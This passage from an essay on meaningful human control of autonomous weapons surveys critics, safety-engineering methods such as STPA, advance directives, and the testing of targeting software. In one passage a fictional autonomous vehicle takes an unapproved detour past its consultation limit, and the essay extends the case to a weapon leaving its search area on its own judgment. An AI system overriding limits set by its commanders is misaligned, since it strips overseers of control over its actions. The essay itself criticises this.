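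Some invented numbers help to test the first half of the argument. Suppose that analysts would need three hours to search a set of images by eye, and that software does it in one minute and marks 40 vehicles. If an officer then spends 30 seconds checking each vehicle, the whole process takes 21 minutes. That is 21 times as long as the software alone, but still almost nine times as fast as analysts working without it. The main pressure to skip the checks comes from an enemy who skips them and is ready 20 minutes earlier. An army may decide that the delay is too risky, but it would still be able to do the checks.

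Hälterlein and Weber's doubt that operators can understand the software is stronger for some targets than for others. They ask how an operator could know why the software classifies a shape as a radar. An operator who can see the radar in the image doesn't need to know why, because he can check the result himself. But if the software marks a man as a fighter because of his phone calls, the operator has no image to check. Hälterlein and Weber also say it is difficult to imagine a trustworthy result for human combatants without a deeper understanding of the situation.

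### Shells, orders and slipping standards

Commanders never had full control over artillery, and few people conclude that they had none. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the point it aims at, and that they scatter evenly in all directions along a normal curve. The share that lands more than *R* metres away is then:

2^−(R/50)²

If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point and the errors follow a circular normal distribution, one shell in 16 will land more than 100 metres away and about one in 65,500 more than 200 metres away. The commander cannot predict where any one shell will fall, but can make it very unlikely that a shell will reach a village by aiming 200 metres from it instead of 100. This kind of control requires reliable knowledge of the errors and the power to set limits, but does not require predicting each event.

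Critics reasonably reply that gunners have measured how shells scatter, and the scatter is much the same from one valley to the next, whereas the errors of recognition software depend on what is in the area. Suchman cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who in the 1980s distinguished between testing whether a program follows its specifications and knowing whether those specifications fit the real world. Tests on a range cannot fully establish that fit. The comparison with artillery therefore works best for weapons with stable, known errors. With other weapons, a commander can still reduce the harm by choosing an empty area, as with the loitering munition sent to one square kilometre.

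Another reply is that institutions can control what no individual can. From 2007, three successive commanders in Afghanistan issued orders to limit air strikes that might kill civilians. Gregory writes that McChrystal's order of July 2009 was more successful than the earlier ones, and cites an American air commander who thought daily pressure on officers mattered more than the new wording. But two months later a strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz killed at least 60 civilians, and the Uruzgan strike followed within half a year. The orders are evidence that an institution can change how its members use force, but not that it can prevent every disaster.

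In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives", under which people would authorise certain actions before machines carry them out faster than anyone could follow. This would answer the temporal objection, because people would deliberate before the fighting. It is a weaker answer to the epistemic objection, since the people writing a directive can know even less about the eventual target than an officer watching a screen.

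Critics also object that once people accept that control has degrees, the required degree may fall little by little, as Bode and Watts argue in the case of air defence. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, likewise says that everyday work with such systems increasingly compromises human control, and considers this more important than the prospect of fully autonomous weapons. A fair test would compare what the same institution required at different times. The result for the American directive is mixed, since its 2023 revision dropped one limit on weapons and added another.

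The other worry is that human approval makes attacks look legitimate. In her 2025 chapter, Suchman writes that the idea of meaningful human control leaves the belief that people can fight wars rationally "largely unchallenged". An army that can say a human approved every strike may face fewer questions, even if the approvals took seconds. This could well be true, but it concerns the effect of claiming control, not whether control is possible. Without some standard for human control, critics would find it harder to object that the approvals took only seconds. Suchman herself calls the demand for meaningful human control "vital" to limiting the automation of war.

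Suchman would extend the standard of meaningful human control instead of abandoning it. Her example is Katharine Gun, a translator at a British intelligence agency who in 2003 leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before a vote on invading Iraq. She asks whether meaningful human control should include the power to refuse to use a weapon at all in an illegal war, and she wants citizens to have more say over whether wars begin. This demand would make little sense if complexity ruled out human control.

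### Three policies from one critique

The table records what each author says is impossible and what they want done.

| Author | Is meaningful human control impossible? | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Suchman and Weber (2016) | They do not say so | Stronger arguments against automating weapons, and clear human responsibility |
| Suchman (2016, 2025) | No; she says this of autonomous weapons that lawfully select people | A ban, and eventually demilitarisation |
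| Hälterlein and Weber (2024) | Yes, for complex systems, at least unless armies give up speed | They end without a proposal |
| Schwarz (2018, 2021) | She doubts that people can keep moral control | To keep the legal concept without mistaking it for moral agency |
| Ekelhof (2018) | No | To judge control across the whole targeting cycle |

Suchman argues that if no machine can tell who is a lawful target, a weapon that selects people by itself breaks the law and should be banned. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, she goes further and asks governments to move money from algorithmic warfare to negotiation and eventual demilitarisation. A reader could also combine Hälterlein and Weber's conclusion with the common demand that states ban weapons nobody can meaningfully control, which would support a much wider ban than most governments would consider.

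Others use the same picture of distributed agency to ask for better rules. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* imagines an autonomous weapon killing six noncombatants and argues that investigators should look at the designers and the campaign planner as well as the operator. In *Compliance Trap*, a report for Article 36, Holder (2022) uses Uruzgan to criticise the assumption that civilians are safe enough if armies follow existing law. On that view, states need rules that address how people come to see a convoy as a threat, because everyone involved can believe they are complying with the law.

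People who want to drop the standard can also use this critique. If an ordinary F-16 pilot would fail a test of meaningful human control, a government can say that the test is wrong and that existing law is enough. Ekelhof thinks the concept may not be the best way to describe the human role, and warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. But she still thinks the concept is useful for setting a threshold of acceptable behaviour, as long as people apply it to the organisation and not just the pilot.

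Knowing that agency is distributed is not enough to choose between these policies. The choice also depends on how often the weapons will fail, how bad the failures will be, what people would do without the weapons, and who must prove the case. Suchman puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons, and asks them for more than general claims about progress in AI. In practice they would have to show that a particular weapon's errors are known for a particular kind of place, and that people can limit the damage.

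## Engineering studies of how to keep weapons under control

Safety engineers accept much of what the critics say about complexity, including that accidents arise from the way many people, machines and rules interact. But they treat this as a design problem and look for limits that would keep the whole system safe. Armed forces have used some of the engineers' methods on real weapons, while other proposals have not been put into practice.

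### Control as enforcing limits

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines control more modestly than the critics do. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she describes it as enforcing limits on how a system behaves, for example that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart or that weapons must never launch by accident. Governments set limits for manufacturers and armed forces, commanders for operators, and operators for machines. Each level needs feedback from the one below, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing whether others are keeping to it. Training, law and an organisation's culture also count as forms of control.

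In one of her examples, a Navy pilot carrying out a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile that was better placed. A rule that the software may never replace a dummy missile with a live one would have prevented this. More reliable parts would not have, because the pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed.

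An engineer can impose such a rule without predicting every event, so this kind of control is possible even if nobody can foresee all of a system's interactions. But someone must still identify the danger first. Leveson concedes that engineers now build systems they cannot test exhaustively and whose harmful behaviour they cannot fully anticipate. She therefore wants simpler designs as well as better analysis, and would keep AI out of nuclear command because she thinks nobody can justify trusting it enough. AI models have become far more capable since 2019, but her objection is about rare failures, which can remain even when average scores rise.

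### Searching for unsafe commands

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding dangers in advance, for working engineers. Analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for ways each dangerous case could arise.

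The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA to assess the country's ballistic missile defences, which combine radars, ships and interceptors from programmes that had developed separately. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the work with a fictional interceptor. Its "fire enable" command allows the launch station to accept orders to fire. Failing to send the command keeps the interceptor on the ground, which weakens the defence but cannot cause an accidental launch, while sending it by mistake removes one of the barriers to an accidental launch.

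The fictional system sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the computer has at least one active track. Operators choose the rules for when a track stops being active, such as after a confirmed intercept. If they switch off all of these rules, old tracks stay active indefinitely. A mistaken "weapons free" would then enable firing with no target in the sky, even though no part has failed. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 had a similar cause. Preventing the software from running with every rule switched off would remove the danger.

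Pereira and colleagues report that the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept. But they worked for the agency or its safety contractor. Their published example is also invented, so outsiders cannot tell what the analysis found in the real system or whether it prevented an accident.

The wider evidence for STPA has similar limits. According to Leveson and Thomas, it has found every cause that older methods found, and more, in all comparisons so far, and it cost less, but they developed the method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. The company concluded that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is more persuasive because it comes from a working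 system, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about computer services, not weapons.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, McCarthy (2013) applied her approach to a Patriot battery's destruction of a British Tornado. He drew heavily on the British inquiry and describes many of the same faults, so the thesis is weak evidence that the method discovers new ones. His contribution is to ask who was responsible for enforcing each limit, at every level up to the headquarters. He also identifies a hazard that nobody can remove, which is that friendly aircraft have to fly within range of the missiles that protect the same area. Safety therefore depends on identifying aircraft correctly and on being able to end an engagement after launch.

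### A limit for targeting software

The same questions apply to a targeting decision-support system. Suppose a program proposes fixed targets from an intelligence database, and the army wants to avoid attacking buildings that are no longer military, like the school in Minab. One unsafe action is to send an officer a target that nobody has checked against recent images. To prevent this, the program could propose a building only after an analyst has confirmed its military use from an image less than 30 days old. The table adds unsafe actions of the other three types. All the limits are illustrative.

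| Problem with the command | Unsafe action | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program detects a new fence or playground but sends no warning | Any such change suspends the target until an analyst clears it |
| Given wrongly | The program proposes a building from an outdated entry | No proposal without a confirmed image less than 30 days old |
| Given at the wrong time | An officer approves the target before the latest image arrives | The approval button stays locked until the folder is complete |
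| Stopped too soon | Staff stop watching the building once someone has approved the attack | A person checks again shortly before launch and can cancel |

Enforcing the 30-day limit would require work beyond the officer's screen. Designers would have to build the lock, the intelligence agency would have to date its entries and pass on corrections, and commanders would have to decide who may override it. Someone would also have to count the overrides, because the limit would have little effect if staff used them for 900 of 1,000 targets.

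At half an hour per building, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. An army with several weeks to prepare for a war could do that, but the analysts would still miss a school that looks like a barracks from above.

### Four properties derived from tracking and tracing

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from philosophy instead of accidents. They turn Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions into four properties that engineers could design for:

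1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and its AI stays inside it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. This domain also covers where the system ought to operate. A hammer can injure a person, for example, but that is not what people ought to use it for.
2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings, each other's limits and who is in charge.
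3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to human decisions. People who make morally important decisions know at the time that they are responsible, and investigators can later trace any outcome back to those decisions.

The first property mainly supports tracking, because it keeps the machine out of situations where it could not respond to the relevant reasons. The fourth lets an investigator check tracing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this is more demanding than the original condition.

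The F/A-18 shooting illustrates the second and third properties. The tactical director used "ready" in a sense that did not match the system's setting. He also had authority over the launchers but lacked the knowledge to use it safely. Under the third property, the army should have given him that knowledge before holding him responsible.

An army could misuse the third property by arguing that an officer with ten seconds per target has little ability and therefore little responsibility. To prevent this, the paper requires that the system's abilities and authority trace back to the responsibilities of particular people, who may be designers or managers. If nobody in the organisation can carry the responsibility, the system fails the test and the army should not use it.

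The properties are so far only a proposal. The researchers derived them by discussing what would satisfy tracking and tracing, and illustrated them with an automated car and a program that scores job interviews, but did not measure whether systems with these properties cause less harm. They acknowledge that the boundaries of the domain will remain imprecise and that moral limits are the hardest to enforce. For example, an engineer can program a drone to stay out of a village but cannot give it a sensor that measures whether civilian harm would be excessive.

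### Binding instructions before launch

Kate Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command* proposes that, before a mission, commanders write advance control directives for weapons that act too fast for anyone to supervise or that spend weeks out of contact. She models these on advance care directives, in which patients list the treatments they would want withheld if they could no longer decide for themselves.

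Before signing the directive, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast systems, such as automatic cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea drones, so that people could follow and judge each decision. The directive would then list the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions covered, the legal duties, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also specify who is responsible for each function and what records the weapon must keep.

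The main objection is that a commander cannot foresee how circumstances will change. Devitt herself cites some of the best evidence for this, medical research which found that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and real cases vary more than any conversation can cover. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that designers can restrict it to a few functions. That makes the weapon more likely to follow its instructions, but does not help if those instructions no longer fit the circumstances.

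The directive for the loitering munition that searches for enemy radars could forbid attacks beside clinics, but the munition could not comply because it detects only radar signals. A directive can restrict a weapon only according to things the weapon can measure, such as its position, the time or the number of attacks it has made. For everything else, the commander has to choose a place and a period in which little is likely to change.

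Devitt says the chapter only proposes a method. Researchers could test it by asking commanders to write directives for a war game, introducing events they had not planned for, and counting the simulated attacks that the same commanders would have wanted to stop.

A later chapter by Adam Hepworth and colleagues, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, uses the phrase differently. It builds on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. In its fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital and must consult the commander before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, and the vehicle's message doesn't reach the commander. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

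Most people would want an ambulance to behave like this. But a weapon with the same freedom might leave its search area because it calculated that doing so served the commander's purpose, and seeking approval afterwards could not undo an attack. A limit the machine may override is no longer a limit in Leveson's sense. The December 2025 Geneva text was stricter and called for states to prevent weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters.

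### Why the search area matters

Limits on area are among the easiest for a weapon to obey, and simple arithmetic can estimate what they achieve. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argued that the Geneva talks should concentrate on reducing inadvertent attacks instead of on human control as a process. The number of wrongful attacks a commander should expect connects the two, because it depends partly on limits the commander sets:

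expected wrongful attacks = look-alikes per square kilometre × area × chance of a false match

Suppose that each square kilometre contains an average of 0.02 civilian objects that resemble the target, and that the weapon wrongly matches 5% of them. A search of 100 square kilometres covers two such objects on average and leads to an expected 0.1 wrongful attacks per mission. A search of 10 square kilometres leads to an expected 0.01. Over 100 missions, the expected total is ten wrongful attacks with the larger search area and one with the smaller.

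These numbers are hypothetical. The calculation assumes that the look-alikes are spread evenly, that none arrive or leave, that the false-match rate is the same everywhere, and that the weapon examines each look-alike once and attacks whatever matches. The table changes some of these assumptions.

| Assumption | 100 km² | 10 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The weapon passes each object five times, with a new 5% chance each time | 0.45 | 0.045 |
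| Fog raises the false-match rate to 20% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Both look-alikes are in a village inside the smaller area | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A longer mission can raise the figure by allowing more passes and giving civilian vehicles time to drive in, so limits on duration matter too. A munition with a single warhead would have a somewhat lower figure than the original example, because it might hit the real target before it found a look-alike. The formula leaves out civilians who die beside a correctly identified target.

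A smaller area also requires better intelligence. If a radar could be anywhere in the 100 square kilometres, searching a tenth of the area finds it only one time in ten. Ten small searches covering the whole area would find the radar and lead to 0.1 wrongful attacks, the same as one large search. Searching a smaller area therefore reduces wrongful attacks only if the commander knows which ten square kilometres to choose or accepts that the target may escape.

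### Testing, and testing again

The false-match rate has to come from tests. If a weapon examines 59 civilian objects that resemble its targets without a false match, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without an error. Either result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The sensor could report the same confidence and be wrong in fog, or when facing cardboard cut-outs made to deceive it.

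Rare faults matter in war because they have so many chances to occur. McCarthy relays the Defense Science Board's point that, with over 60 Patriot units deployed in the 2003 war, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. The board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many realistic exercises before the war, but armed forces deployed it without a robust fix.

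Legal reviews of new weapons could make such results harder to ignore. In a 2017 paper, the organisation Article 36 proposed that reviewers also assess human control. It turned its four elements of control into questions for reviewers, such as what the weapon reports to its commander after launch. A weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area or a shorter mission. The paper sets no standard for passing, so two countries could ask the same questions about the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

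A review covers only the configuration the reviewers examined. Article 36 gives the example of an armed drone under direct human control that begins to take targeting instructions from a separate computer. The combination needs a new review even though the aircraft is the same. Software updates raise the same problem. An update might stop a weapon from confusing buses with missile launchers but make it confuse tractors with launchers, and trials done before the update would not reveal this.

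Repeating 3,000 field trials at 100 a day would take a month, so an army that updated its software monthly would hardly ever use a fully tested version. Testers can run the software on recorded images much faster, but old recordings do not contain an enemy's new disguises. A reasonable compromise is to retest on all the recordings after every update and to repeat field trials when the update affects how the weapon recognises or chooses targets.

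A weapon that keeps learning in the field changes without an official update, so by the time it attacks, it may differ from the version that passed the tests. Designers can prevent this by locking the software before launch. Even then, a trained model has no readable list of rules for an inspector to check, so testers must infer its behaviour from samples. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds that an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic and distributed, which makes its hazards harder to identify and predict. Researchers have begun to adapt Leveson's method to such systems, but the demonstration in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a very simple control system, much simpler than a weapon on a battlefield.

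Groups of weapons are even harder to test, because testing each weapon alone does not reveal how they will affect one another. If ten drones can each be in one of five modes, such as searching or attacking, the group has 9,765,625 possible combinations, even before testers vary the weather or delay a message. Many combinations will be equivalent, but testers may not know in advance which are dangerous.

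A safeguard can also fail because of communication between drones. Suppose two drones must agree before either attacks, and each has a 5% chance of a false match. If they identify objects independently, both will be wrong about the same object 0.25% of the time. If the second drone accepts the first one's report, the error rate is still 5%. Designers could prevent drones from sharing identifications until both have made their own. That would slow the attack slightly but give testers a much simpler system to examine.

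Armies have to ask for such features when they buy a weapon. The specification for the fictional interceptor requires accidental launch to be "improbable", which a supplier and a buyer could interpret very differently unless the contract also includes a number and a test. A contract could also require a search area that the software cannot extend, records that investigators can read, notice of every update, and the right to retest the weapon before using each update. Australia has published an outline of its controls on weapons, which Devitt summarises. The controls run from design and testing to the decision to use a weapon and include an auditable record of decisions, but the outline is not evidence of how well they work.

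Pereira and colleagues point out that a safety assessment late in development leaves less freedom to change the design. If the requirements did not include a limit from the start, the army may have to settle for an instruction in the operator's manual.
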